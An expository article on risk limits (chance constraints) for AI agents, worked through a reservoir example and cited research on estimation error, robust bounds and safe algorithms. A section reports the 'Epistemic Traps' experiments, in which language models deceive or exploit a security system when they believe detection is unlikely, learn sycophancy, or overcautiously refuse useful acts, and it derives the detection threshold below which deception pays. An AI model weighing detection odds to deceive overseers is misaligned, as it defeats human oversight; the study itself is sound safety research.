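# Whose probability counts when an AI agent must keep risk below a limit

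## What does a risk limit ask of an agent?

A risk limit is a rule that allows an action or plan only if the probability of a specified harm is at most a threshold, usually written ε. Operations researchers have worked with such rules since the 1950s and call them chance constraints. They suit problems in which ruling out all harm would require giving up too much or leave no permissible option. For example, no dam can hold back every conceivable flood, so a dam's owner accepts a small enough chance of overflow.

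AI safety researchers would like to put the same kind of rule on AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions toward a goal with little supervision. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several research programmes that aim to build AI systems that meet their specification with a guaranteed probability. A risk limit lets an agent do whatever is most valuable as long as the chance of harm stays low, but in many designs the agent itself estimates that chance.

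### The parts of the instruction

An agent that plans ahead needs a world model to predict the consequences of its actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as something that takes the agent's current picture of its surroundings and a candidate action, and returns a probability distribution over what happens next, including rewards and safety costs. Some world models predict whole video frames, while others predict only the few quantities that matter for the task.

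The harm is an event, H, that either happens or does not. With a for the action and V for the value of the outcome, the instruction reads:

maximise E[V | a] subject to P(H | a) ≤ ε

A risk limit rules out any action with a risk above ε, however large the gain, but doesn't penalize risk below ε. So wherever more risk brings more value, the best permitted action has a risk of exactly ε, and an agent that underestimates P even slightly will exceed the limit.

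Limiting a probability is different from limiting average harm. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) studies fine-tuning, in which a language model is trained further for a new task. This can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Developers often cap the average deterioration over a set of safety examples. But if one example in twenty worsens by 20 points and the rest don't change, the average deterioration is only 1 point, which looks harmless. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the share of examples that worsen by more than a set amount, to 5% in their main experiments. However, a chance constraint counts how often a threshold is exceeded and ignores by how much, so the definition of H matters a great deal.

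*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that society decide what risk is acceptable, ideally by collective deliberation. That decision would fix H and ε but not P.

### When the distribution was given

*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) introduced the method of that name for planning over time under uncertainty. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) showed that, under certain conditions, such a problem turns into an ordinary optimisation problem with no random elements. Water managers found this useful. In *Optimal Capacities for a Multireservoir System Using the Linear Decision Rule* (Nayak and Arora, 1971), the management of several reservoirs could specify a minimum free height below the top of each dam and the highest acceptable probability of falling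 short of it. A simple rule for releasing water then reduced the problem to a linear program.

The random elements can drop out only because the planner already knows their distribution. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) objected that chance constraints require knowing the distribution behind the data, which often nobody does. Assuming a known distribution may be tolerable for a factory or a river with decades of records, but an agent that learns about its surroundings while acting in them starts without that knowledge.

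### A reservoir at night

Suppose an AI agent manages a reservoir overnight. Stored water earns money the next day, so the agent earns more by leaving less free height between the forecast water level and the top of the dam. It is instructed to keep the probability of overtopping, water running over the top of the dam, at or below 1% each night. The morning water level will differ somewhat from the agent's forecast, and water will overtop the dam if the level exceeds the forecast by more than the free height.

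The standard deviation of that error, σ, measures its typical size, and k is the free height in units of σ. If the error is normally distributed with mean zero, the chance of overtopping is 1 − Φ(k), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Setting this chance to 0.01 gives k = 2.33. The chance is 2.3% at k = 2 and about 0.13% at k = 3. The probabilistic rule has become a fixed line 2.33σ below the top of the dam, and the agent will plan to fill the reservoir exactly to that line.

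*Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) describes a real counterpart to the example. The upper reservoir at Taum Sauk in Missouri had no spillway, and operators ran its pumps remotely, on a schedule set partly by economics. On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled the reservoir, the dam gave way, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. Pumping had also overtopped the Cabin Creek dam in Colorado, designed at about the same time, but that dam survived. Cabin Creek's maximum operating level was six feet below the crest of the rockfill, whereas Taum Sauk routinely stored water six to eight feet up a ten-foot wall on top of the crest. Hendron and colleagues attribute the contrast to different tolerances for risk among engineers. Because a dam can survive overtopping, a limit on the probability of overtopping is not the same as a limit on the probability of collapse.

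### Which probability?

Nothing in "P(H) ≤ 1%" tells the agent which P to use. Say the agent has estimated from one season of data that σ is 10 cm, and leaves 23.3 cm. The dam's operator has longer records and puts σ at 12 cm. On that figure 23.3 cm is only 1.94σ, and the chance of overtopping is 2.6%. Neither party has made a slip in the arithmetic, yet one estimate permits the action and the other forbids it. The limit could refer to any of these:

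- the true chance, which follows from the process that really moves the water and which nobody observes directly;
- the agent's posterior estimate, which averages over the hypotheses in its world model, each weighted by its probability after the data;
- the operator's estimate, from whoever deploys the agent and answers for the dam;
- the upper probability of a set, the highest probability of H under any distribution in the set, whether the set holds all distributions that might be true (an ambiguity set) or represents a belief too vague for one distribution (a credal set);
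- an independent assessor's estimate, from someone who gains nothing by a low figure.

People downstream may hold yet another estimate, and the parties need not agree.

The true chance of harm is what matters to anyone at risk, but an agent cannot look it up before acting. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) knew it only because they had built the simulation. They simulated a game with ten possible actions in which too high a reward sets off an explosion, and compared several guardrails, which block any action whose estimated chance of harm exceeds a threshold. They call the guardrail that uses the true chance "cheating". At a strict threshold, both this guardrail and one that used the agent's posterior estimate kept explosions near zero. At looser thresholds, the posterior guardrail allowed frequent explosions. The agent also generally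 earned less reward with it than with the cheating guardrail.

The posterior estimate is the convenient choice because the agent already computes it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model through experience and use it to help verify their behaviour. The value of such a check depends on the model. In the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier certifies that the system meets its safety specification relative to the world model, so even a correct certificate does not guarantee safety if that model is wrong.

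### One night or a lifetime

A limit also needs a unit of time. It can apply per action (each night's filling), per episode (one wet season, say) or over the agent's whole lifetime. If each of n independent actions carries a probability p of harm, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 10% risk taken 25 times therefore gives about a 93% chance of at least one harm. Bengio and colleagues make this calculation to explain why their cheating guardrail, which had the correct probabilities and enforced the limit on every step, still often failed at a threshold of 10% in a game that lasted up to 25 steps.

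The reservoir agent does no better with a limit of 1% a night. Over a year of independent nights, the chance of at least one overtopping is about 97%. If the operator meant 1% a year, the limit has to cover all the nights jointly. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* treats this kind of problem mathematically. A simple and safe method is to divide the 1% by 365. This works even when the nights are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. Each night's limit is then about 0.0027%, and under the normal distribution the free height rises from 2.33σ to about 4.03σ. The extra free height means a moderate loss of water. Evidence for the agent's estimates is harder to get, since it now has to estimate the probability of an event that should occur on one night in a hundred years.

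### A limit on the outputs of AI models

*A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to apply chance constraints to any AI model, from a robot controller to a chatbot. The user specifies the constraints, such as "the reply is harmless", and a maximum probability of violating each. The main model generates candidate outputs, and a second, usually smaller model labels them safe or unsafe. An optimisation step picks the best output whose probability of violation, given its label, stays within the maximum. If no candidate passes, the system falls back on a default such as braking or declining to answer.

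To calculate this probability, Kim and colleagues run the classifier on "internal test data", examples with known safety labels, and count how often it errs. They don't use the classifier's confidence in itself. They then apply Bayes' rule, using the user's estimate of how common unsafe cases are as the prior. Suppose the classifier passes 0.2% of unsafe examples and 90% of safe ones. If the user estimates that 5% of candidates are unsafe, an output that passes has a 0.012% chance of being unsafe. If the user's estimate is 50%, the chance is 0.22%. A threshold of 0.1% would therefore allow the output under the first estimate and block it under the second.

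Training also draws on the internal test data, so a plain count of errors would understate the classifier's error rates. Kim and colleagues use a pessimistic count, which treats an unsafe example as a miss if a shift of size ξ in the classifier's internal score would have made it one. They prove that the classifier's real error rates then lie within the pessimistic bounds, and that any output the optimisation step finds under those bounds satisfies the original chance constraint. The proof assumes that the test examples cover the real inputs closely enough and that the classifier is smooth enough to give nearby inputs nearby scores. In practice they tune ξ by its effect on performance, and they acknowledge that it may be smaller than the theory requires. The probability they define as real also includes the user's prior, so the guarantee does not protect against a wrong prior.

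The results are strong where labelled data are plentiful. In a simulated navigation task, with five million safe and five million unsafe examples, the system had 3 collisions in ten million actions, while a standard method with a similar level of reward had between 1,000 and 3,000. But the same simulator produced the examples and ran the test, so conditions were about as favourable as they could be. For the chatbot, another model supplied the labels, so "harmful" meant whatever that model scored as harmful. Kim and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the test data needed, which grows as α⁻²ⁿ for an error rate α and inputs of n dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the error rate raises the bound about a millionfold, though the amount actually needed may be far lower. The limit also applies to each output separately, so a chatbot that gives a million replies a day can meet a 0.1% limit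 and still give a thousand harmful ones.

Other limits on language models define the probability differently. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) limits the share of false answers among those a system returns. It defines the probability over the answers the model might generate to a given question.

### How the estimate goes wrong

An estimate of P(H) can be too low because the agent has too little data. If the true chance of overtopping is 3% a night, there is still about a one in twenty chance of a hundred nights without overtopping, which could make the risk seem to be below a limit of 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without a failure, from which one might conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails on average once in a million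 miles would drive that far without a failure 37% of the time. More data reduces this error.

More data does not fix a misspecified model, one whose hypotheses leave out the process that really generates events. If storms produce large forecast errors more often than any normal distribution allows, a longer record only makes the agent more confident in the normal distribution that fits best, which is still wrong. Self-driving cars face a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them, and a model that treats drivers' habits as fixed will miss the change.

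Incentives can also bias the estimate, even when the agent has no intent to deceive. The reservoir agent profits whenever its estimate of the risk is low. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An agent that searches thousands of plans for the most profitable one under the limit will tend to find plans whose risk its model understates.

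People do this too. *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse* (Leonard, 2007) describes the Missouri Highway Patrol's findings on Taum Sauk. Every foot of water in the reservoir meant profitable electricity, and the plant's superintendent felt pressure from superiors after lowering the level by two feet as a precaution. The company reprogrammed the emergency probes to stop the pumps only after a full minute under water, and someone moved the upper probes so high that the water never touched them on the morning of the collapse. Nobody admitted to moving them. The probes had also been giving false alarms when wind drove waves against them, so there was an innocent reason to make them less sensitive.

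## What goes wrong when the agent's own model is mistaken?

A learning agent usually starts with a set of hypotheses about how the world works and a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. Bayes' rule shifts probability toward the hypotheses that predicted the data better. If the true process is one of the hypotheses, enough data will usually lead the agent to it. If it isn't, the model is misspecified, and the agent grows confident in a false hypothesis instead. The error can be hard to notice because that hypothesis predicts better on average than the others.

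### Where beliefs settle

Statisticians measure how far a hypothesis M is from the true distribution Q by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(Q‖M) = Σ Q(y) ln [Q(y) / M(y)]

The sum runs over all possible outcomes y. The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short argument for why it governs learning, drawing on statistical work by Berk from 1966. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. After t observations, the odds of M₁ against M₂ are therefore roughly the prior odds times

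exp{t [D(Q‖M₂) − D(Q‖M₁)]}

Even a small difference in divergence settles the matter eventually, and the posterior ends up on whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth.

In the reservoir example, say the forecast error is normal with a standard deviation of 10 cm on 98% of nights. On the other 2%, storms raise the standard deviation to 40 cm. The agent assumes one normal distribution for every night and learns only its standard deviation, σ. The closest such distribution has the same variance as the true mixture, so the agent settles on σ = 11.4 cm. For a limit of 1% a night, it leaves 26.5 cm of free height. The true chance of overtopping is then 0.9%, so an operator who checked the records would find nothing wrong.

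With a limit of 1% a year, or about 0.0027% a night, the agent leaves 4.03σ of free height, which is 46 cm. That is ample on ordinary nights, but the water overtops the dam on one storm night in eight. The true chance of overtopping is 0.25% a night, about 90 times the limit, and 60% over a year. Meeting the limit would take about 1.2 m of free height.

With σ = 30 cm the agent would leave that much. But σ = 30 cm fits ordinary nights so badly that a typical month of data shifts the odds by a factor of about 11 million in favor of 11.4 cm. The divergence weights each outcome by how often it occurs, so misjudging the chance of overtopping by a factor of 90 adds only about 0.009 to it per night, while moving σ to 30 cm adds 0.54. Mathematical bounds that assume the truth is among the agent's hypotheses do not apply to this agent.

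Instead of modelling the errors, the agent could count how often a plan would have failed in past data. In *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, Deo and Murthy (2025) explain that this stops working for risks below 1/N, where N is the number of observations. A plan with such a risk fails less than once, on average, in N observations, so the count is often zero even if the risk is far above the limit. With 1,000 nights of records and a limit of 0.0027%, a plan with a true risk of 0.05%, 18 times too high, would pass 61% of the time. In Deo and Murthy's transport problem with 1,000 observations, the optimised plans missed every target stricter than 1%, and their true risk never fell below 0.1%, however strict the target. To estimate rarer failures, the agent has to assume something about the shape of the tail, and that assumption can also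 be wrong.

### Searching for plans that pass

An agent that compares many plans also tends to choose one whose value it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than estimated, even when the estimate for each option is right on average, because a high estimate is partly due to error in that option's favor. If three options are all truly worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, it averages about 2.

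Real differences between the options weaken the effect, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted them to an error in their simulation, and they published corrected figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). When the options' true values lie one standard deviation apart, the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54, up from the 0.22 they originally reported.

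A risk limit does not rank plans by risk, but it still favors plans whose risk the agent has underestimated. Suppose an agent considers 200 plans, each with a true risk of 2%, and the limit is 1%. Its estimates are off by a random factor, as often too high as too low, and about two thirds of them fall within a factor of two of the truth. (Formally, the factor is lognormal with a log standard deviation of ln 2.) A plan passes if its estimate is half the true risk or less, which happens 16% of the time. So about 32 plans appear to meet the limit, but all of them exceed it. The safest-looking plan will typically have an estimated risk of around 0.3%. This happens even though the agent's estimates are not optimistic as a group, since they average 2.5%.

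If the agent used a stricter threshold and accepted only plans with an estimated risk of 0.1% or less, the chance that any of the 200 plans passed would be under 0.2%. But it would also reject 99% of the plans with a true risk of 0.5%, which are well within the limit.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which treats each estimate as a noisy measurement and pulls it toward the typical value for options of that kind. The correction therefore relies on the agent being right about that typical value. Suppose a typical plan has a risk of 2%, and true risks vary as widely as the errors in the estimates. An estimate of 1% then implies a risk of about 1.6%, and the agent should accept only estimates below about 0.4%. But if the agent wrongly believes that a typical plan has a risk of 0.5%, the same correction turns an estimate of 1% into 0.8%, and the agent accepts the plan.

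Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, describe the same effect for budgets. A planner who accepts only strategies whose estimated average cost is within budget will tend to accept those whose cost it has underestimated. They also derive a margin of error for limits on probabilities. With n independent observations and G candidate strategies, the true chance of going over budget exceeds the observed share by at most

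δ = √[ln(2G/η) / (2n)]

for all candidates at once, with probability at least 1 − η. The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm, so searching widely costs little. Observations are the expensive part. One of Kim and Jang's tests used data on 349 people from a trial of an app for drinking less, and compared 17 strategies for sending notifications. At 95% confidence δ is about 0.10, so a 20% limit on the chance of sending too many notifications guarantees only about 30%.

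For the reservoir agent's 200 plans, a margin of half a percentage point would require about 180,000 independent nights, or nearly 500 years of records. The formula is conservative because it holds for any distribution, so fewer nights might be enough in practice. Simulating more nights in the agent's own world model would not help. Kim and Jang count only real participants toward n, and their guarantee does not cover distributions from an estimated predictive model.

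### Limiting the algorithm instead of the belief

Thomas and colleagues, in a paper whose later version appeared in *Science*, distinguish two probabilities, and the distinction explains how the 32 plans passed. One is the chance that a given plan causes harm, here 2%. The other is the chance that the procedure for choosing a plan from data returns an unsafe one. In the example, that chance is practically 100%, because some plan is almost certain to pass and none of them is safe.

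Thomas and colleagues argue that an agent can't control the risk of choosing an unsafe plan just by requiring its belief that the plan is safe, given the data, to be at least 1 − δ. They consider measures of belief based on likelihoods or standard statistical bounds. For any single unsafe plan, there is a chance of up to δ that misleading data will make it qualify. With |Θ| plans to choose from, these chances can add up, and the probability of ending with an unsafe plan can be as large as min{1, δ|Θ|}. At δ = 1%, that is 20% for 20 plans and 100% for 200.

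This is a worst case, and many problems will be milder. A Bayesian posterior calculated from the right prior also already allows for selection, as Smith and Winkler's correction does, but this guarantees nothing if the agent's prior or hypotheses are wrong.

Thomas and colleagues place the constraint on the algorithm instead. An algorithm a turns a data set D into a plan a(D), and the designer must ensure that

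Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where g is positive for any unsafe plan. The probability is now taken over the data sets that the algorithm might have received. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Their first example, which predicts students' grades without favouring men or women, splits its data in two. It uses one part to find a promising candidate. From the other part it calculates a high-confidence upper bound on how unfair that candidate is. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the user keeps whatever was in place before.

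Since only one candidate reaches the test, the size of the search no longer matters. If the reservoir agent has a second, independent data set with equally noisy estimates, a plan with a true risk of 2% that passed on the first data would pass again 16% of the time. If the test requires 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, the new estimate must be 0.32% or lower, and such a plan would pass only 0.4% of the time.

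In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, Thomas and colleagues used two algorithms to adjust a person's insulin doses. The standard algorithm often chose doses that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, although its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with three to six months of simulated data. It was constrained to do no worse than the current treatment, which is easier to test than a limit on a very rare event.

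The guarantee holds only if the test data come from the process that the plan will face. Plans that the agent wrongly considers safe could also pass a test on records from a winter without storms. Exact bounds can also require more data than is available, so Thomas and colleagues allow approximate ones, such as those based on Student's t-test, which are least reliable for rare harms. The guarantee also fails if an agent keeps testing new candidates on the same data until one passes, because that candidate may have passed by chance.

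### Data that never contradict the model

An agent that learns while acting also influences which data it gets. If the reservoir agent fills high only when the forecast is calm, its records of high fills cover only calm nights, and its σ will fit them well. Those records don't show what would happen if it filled high before a storm. When the possible harm is severe, the agent may get no evidence against its model until that harm happens.

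Esponda and Pouzo defined Berk-Nash equilibrium for agents like this. In this equilibrium, the agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and it puts all its probability on the hypotheses closest to the truth. The divergence that measures closeness weights each action by how often the agent takes it, so nothing corrects the agent's beliefs about actions it never takes. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if such an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles into one of these equilibria.

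One example is a monopolist that can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, for revenues of 68 and 20. It correctly assumes that demand could be a straight line, but it considers only lines that fall too gently. If it always charges 2, the line that fits best predicts sales of 10 at the high price and revenue of 100, so it raises the price. If it always charges 10, it finds that little sells and lowers the price. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 one time in 36 and believes that both prices earn about 67. It keeps losing revenue by sometimes charging 10, even though it sees the sales from every price it sets.

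*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models, starting with sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. The agent assumes that if users approve of agreement with probability θ, they approve of correction with probability 1 − θ, but in reality the two rates can vary separately. Suppose users approve of 60% of agreeing answers and 90% of corrections. An agent that always agrees learns θ = 0.6, infers that users would approve of only 40% of corrections, and goes on agreeing. An agent that always corrects learns θ = 0.1 and goes on correcting. Correction wins more approval, but both habits are stable because neither produces data that contradict the agent's model.

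Xu and colleagues tested this on six models, from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba's Qwen family and DeepSeek. Each model chose 50 times in a row whether to agree with a mistaken user or correct them, and could see its last ten choices and rewards. Across 100 combinations of reward rates, the models reliably preferred correction only where correction won approval more than half the time and agreement won it less than half the time, as the theory predicts. When both choices had high reward rates, models often got stuck on agreement, and when both had low rates, they kept switching. The results fit the theory, but a model that simply repeated an action after a reward and switched after a failure would show much the same pattern.

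### An agent that misjudges the chance of being caught

The second part of *Epistemic Traps* deals with deception. The agent can act honestly for a certain payoff V_H, or deceive. Deception pays V_S if it succeeds and V_F if someone detects it, with V_S > V_H > V_F. Deception looks worthwhile whenever the agent's estimate of the detection probability is below the critical value

p_critical = (V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F)

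The agent's estimate of the detection rate must stay within some interval. If the agent tries deception, its estimate moves as close to the true rate as the interval allows. Xu and colleagues assume that the true rate is above the critical value, so honesty is the better choice. An agent whose whole interval lies below the critical value will still deceive forever, however often it fails. If the whole interval lies above the critical value, the agent never deceives. If the interval includes values on both sides, the agent can remain honest for a long time, but only because it holds a pessimistic belief that it never tests. A more optimistic belief would fit its record just as well and would lead it to try deception.

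In the experiment on the same six models, exploiting a security system paid 100 if undetected and −100 if detected, while an honest report paid 10, so the critical value was 0.45. System prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, set the believed risk of detection below 10% for an "overconfident" agent and above 90% for a "pessimistic" one. A "conflicted" agent had to use the detection frequency it observed, but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. Xu and colleagues ran each agent ten times at each of 11 true detection rates from 0% to 100%, with 50 steps per run.

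The overconfident agents chose the exploit nearly every time, even when detection was certain. The pessimistic agents almost never chose it, even when there was no risk of detection. The conflicted agents chose it less often as the risk rose, but many still chose it when the risk was above 45%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's priors, more than the real risk, determine whether it is safe. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because the overconfident prompt also told the model to rarely update its estimate, even after failures, and the pessimistic prompt told it that safety was its highest priority. The experiment mainly shows that these models follow such instructions. It doesn't establish whether ordinary training gives models such rigid beliefs about real risks.

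### Would built-in pessimism work?

Xu and colleagues propose designing the agent so that every risk estimate it can form lies above the critical value, and is therefore too high to justify the unsafe act. They suggest several methods, such as a separate risk-assessing module that cannot output a probability below a fixed floor, or training data with many more examples of failure and caution. They have not tested these methods; in their experiment, a prompt made the agent pessimistic. A working floor would have the advantage that neither lucky experience nor a reward for low estimates could push the agent's estimates below it.

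But setting the floor requires knowing the critical value, which depends on what the agent stands to gain. In the experiment, the payoffs were part of the design. If the payoff for an undetected exploit were more than 1,000 instead of 100, the critical value would rise above 0.9, and an agent with a floor of 0.9 might find the exploit worthwhile again. Developers of a general-purpose agent do not know how much it values each outcome, and the stakes change from task to task.

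Under a risk limit the critical value is ε, which the operator knows. An agent that must estimate an act's risk as above ε will never do it. It is hard, however, to decide which acts should have this floor. If it covers every level to which the reservoir agent might fill, the agent never stores any water. If it covers only acts that the designers already know to be unsafe, prohibiting those acts has the same effect and is easier to check. For acts whose risk nobody knows beforehand, the floor replaces the agent's estimate with the designers' guess, even though these acts are the reason for having the agent estimate risk at all.

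Because of that guess, the pessimistic agents in the experiment gave up 90 points a step when there was no risk of detection. That loss is acceptable when the act is a security breach, but many useful acts carry some risk too. With the same rewards and a 20% chance of failure, a useful act would earn 60 points on average against 10 for the safe alternative, and the pessimistic agent would still refuse it. Since it never tries the act, it never collects the data that would correct its belief. The remedy therefore works by creating another self-confirming error, this time on the safe side. The false belief may not be safe everywhere, because an agent convinced that reviewers catch nearly every fault in its work has less reason to look for faults itself.

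## What if only the mean and variance are trusted?

In the storm example, the reservoir agent learned the right variance for its forecast errors but wrongly assumed that they follow a normal distribution. An operator could keep the agent's σ of 11.4 cm and drop that assumption.

The limit then has to refer to more than one P. An ambiguity set, written 𝒫, contains every distribution that might be the true one. The robust limit allows an action only if the risk limit holds for all of them:

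sup P(H | a) ≤ ε, taken over all P in 𝒫

The left-hand side is the worst-case probability, the highest chance of harm under any distribution in the set. Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem (2011) point out in *Distributionally robust joint chance constraints with second-order moment information* that an action meeting the robust limit also meets the ordinary one under the true distribution, provided the set contains that distribution. This holds however many plans the agent has searched. Zhang, Jiang and Shen (2016), in *Ambiguous Chance-Constrained Binary Programs under Mean-Covariance Information*, present ambiguity sets as a natural remedy for the optimizer's curse. But an agent that builds a separate set for each of 200 plans from little data will tend to pick a plan whose set leaves out the true distribution.

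### Cantelli's bound

A moment-based set fixes a few averages, usually the mean and variance, and leaves the shape open. Let Z be the forecast error divided by σ, so that it has mean 0 and variance 1. Cantelli proved in 1928 that for any such Z

P(Z ≥ k) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives a short proof that P(Z ≥ k) is at most 1/(1 + k²) when Z has mean 0 and variance 1 and k is positive. The quantity [(1 + kZ)/(1 + k²)]² is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever Z ≥ k, so its average is at least P(Z ≥ k). Because the quantity is quadratic in Z, its average depends only on the mean and variance of Z. That average is (1 + k²)/(1 + k²)², which equals 1/(1 + k²).

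Setting the bound equal to ε gives k = √[(1 − ε)/ε]. For a limit of 1% a night, k is 9.95, compared with 2.33 under the normal distribution. With σ = 10 cm, the agent must leave 99.5 cm of free height instead of 23.3 cm. In the storm example it would leave 113 cm, and the true chance of overtopping would be about 0.005% a night, roughly 1/200 of the risk the operator was willing to accept.

The mean and variance alone cannot give a better bound, because one distribution reaches this one. In that distribution, which Pinelis (2010) gives in *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli*, Z equals k with probability 1/(1 + k²) and −1/k otherwise. For the reservoir with σ = 10 cm, the water is 1 cm below the forecast on 99 nights in 100. On the other night it rises 99.5 cm above the forecast, exactly to the top of the dam.

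This worst case is unrealistic for a river because errors vary on ordinary nights too, as a month of records would show. It also changes with the plan. If the agent leaves a margin of 50 cm, the worst distribution has a 50 cm surge on 3.8% of nights, as if an opponent chose the weather after seeing the plan. Van Parys, Goulart and Kuhn (2016), in *Generalized Gauss inequalities via semidefinite programming*, say that bounds based only on the mean and variance tend to be overly conservative.

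Forecast errors caused by machinery can fit the two-point pattern more closely than those caused by weather. If a gauge occasionally sticks and the pumps keep running for a fixed time, the forecast will be accurate on nearly every night and wrong by about the same large amount on the rest.

### Adding a single peak

Much of the implausibility lies in the empty gap between the two points. In a one-peaked (unimodal) distribution, errors become rarer the further they are from the most common value. Surges can't cluster at the top of the dam unless smaller errors are at least as common. Ion and colleagues prove that for such distributions

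P(Z ≥ k) ≤ 4/[9(1 + k²)] when k² ≥ 5/3

The probability that a one-peaked variable W lies at least w from zero is at most 4E[W²]/(9w²) when w is large enough. This is the Vysochanskii–Petunin inequality, and substituting W = Z + 1/k and w = k + 1/k into it gives the result.

The requirement at 1% falls to 6.59 standard deviations, or 66 cm. The new worst case is more plausible. On 97% of nights the water ends up 1.5 cm below the forecast. On the other 3% the error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1.5 cm and about +100 cm, and on a third of those nights it is at least 66 cm, so the water reaches the top.

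If the distribution is also symmetric, 4.71 standard deviations are enough. But a storm can raise the water far more than a dry night can lower it, so symmetry would be a poor assumption here. The distribution may not have a single peak either, because a gauge fault that always adds about a metre would create a second one where it would matter most.

Stock returns offer some evidence on how often the assumption holds. Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, tested the returns of 1,748 firms for each quarter from 1991 to 2020, after adjusting for changes in volatility. The tests did not reject a single peak in 96% of cases, or a normal distribution in 54%. However, a quarter has only about 60 trading days, so such tests will miss many departures from either shape.

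Mercadier and Strobel also compared the loss exceeded 1% of the time with the 6.59σ bound, using rolling windows of 60 and 260 days. That loss was never above the bound in more than ten million comparisons for each window length. But the loss and σ came from the same window, so the result shows only that the returns never came close to the worst-case shape, not that a margin based on past data would have covered later losses.

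Bank regulation has a related safeguard. Under the 2009 Basel rules, banks could calculate their likely losses with internal models, and supervisors multiplied the average result by at least 3. Mercadier and Strobel discuss Barrieu and Scandolo's argument that such a multiplier can be understood as protection against assuming the wrong shape for the distribution. Replacing the normal margin with Cantelli's multiplies it by 4.3 at a 1% limit and by 2.7 at 5%. If the distribution has a single peak, the factors are 2.8 and 1.7, so Mercadier and Strobel suggest that multipliers between 2 and 3 could be enough. However, a multiplier does not correct the bank's estimate of σ, so a bank that halves its estimate also halves the capital it must hold.

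### Stricter limits

The margin grows roughly as 1/√ε, so a limit 100 times stricter needs about ten times the free height. Tightening the limit from 1% a night to 1% a year raises the requirement from 2.33σ to 4.03σ under the normal distribution, but from 9.95σ to 191σ under Cantelli's bound. In the storm example, 191σ is 21.8 m of free height, although 1.2 m would be enough. Assuming that the distribution has a single peak lowers this only to 14.5 m, and most reservoirs would have to be kept empty to leave either height free.

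If the pumps and the catchment cannot raise the water more than 2 m above the forecast, 2 m of free height meets any risk limit. Zymler and colleagues warn that leaving out such information can make a robust limit needlessly cautious. But the 2 m maximum does not help plans that leave less than 2 m. For a 1.2 m margin, the two-point distribution stays below the maximum and gives a 0.9% chance of overtopping each night, far above the risk limit.

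### Many quantities, many constraints

A plan often depends on several uncertain quantities at once. Zhang and colleagues give the example of assigning surgeries to an operating room that is open for T hours. Each surgery takes an uncertain time, and yⱼ is 1 if surgery j goes to that room and 0 if not. Let μ hold the mean durations and Σ the covariances, which record how the durations vary together. The robust limit on running late is then equivalent to

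μᵀy + √[(1 − ε)/ε] √(yᵀΣy) ≤ T

The first term is the expected total time and the second is Cantelli's multiple of its standard deviation. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, credit the result to El Ghaoui and colleagues and note that others also discovered it. The formula is a second-order cone constraint, which standard software handles efficiently when the decisions are continuous. Normally distributed durations give the same formula with 2.33 in place of 9.95, so not knowing the distribution's shape makes the computation no harder.

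Computation becomes harder when several constraints must hold jointly. Dividing ε among them, as with the 365 nights, is still safe, and for independent nights it is barely stricter than necessary. But one storm can threaten several constraints at once. Zymler and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which m constraints always fail together. Holding any one of them to ε would be enough, but an equal division holds each to ε/m. An uneven division can do better, though *Optimized Bonferroni Approximations of Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints* (2017) shows that even where an equal division is easy to handle, finding the best division can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

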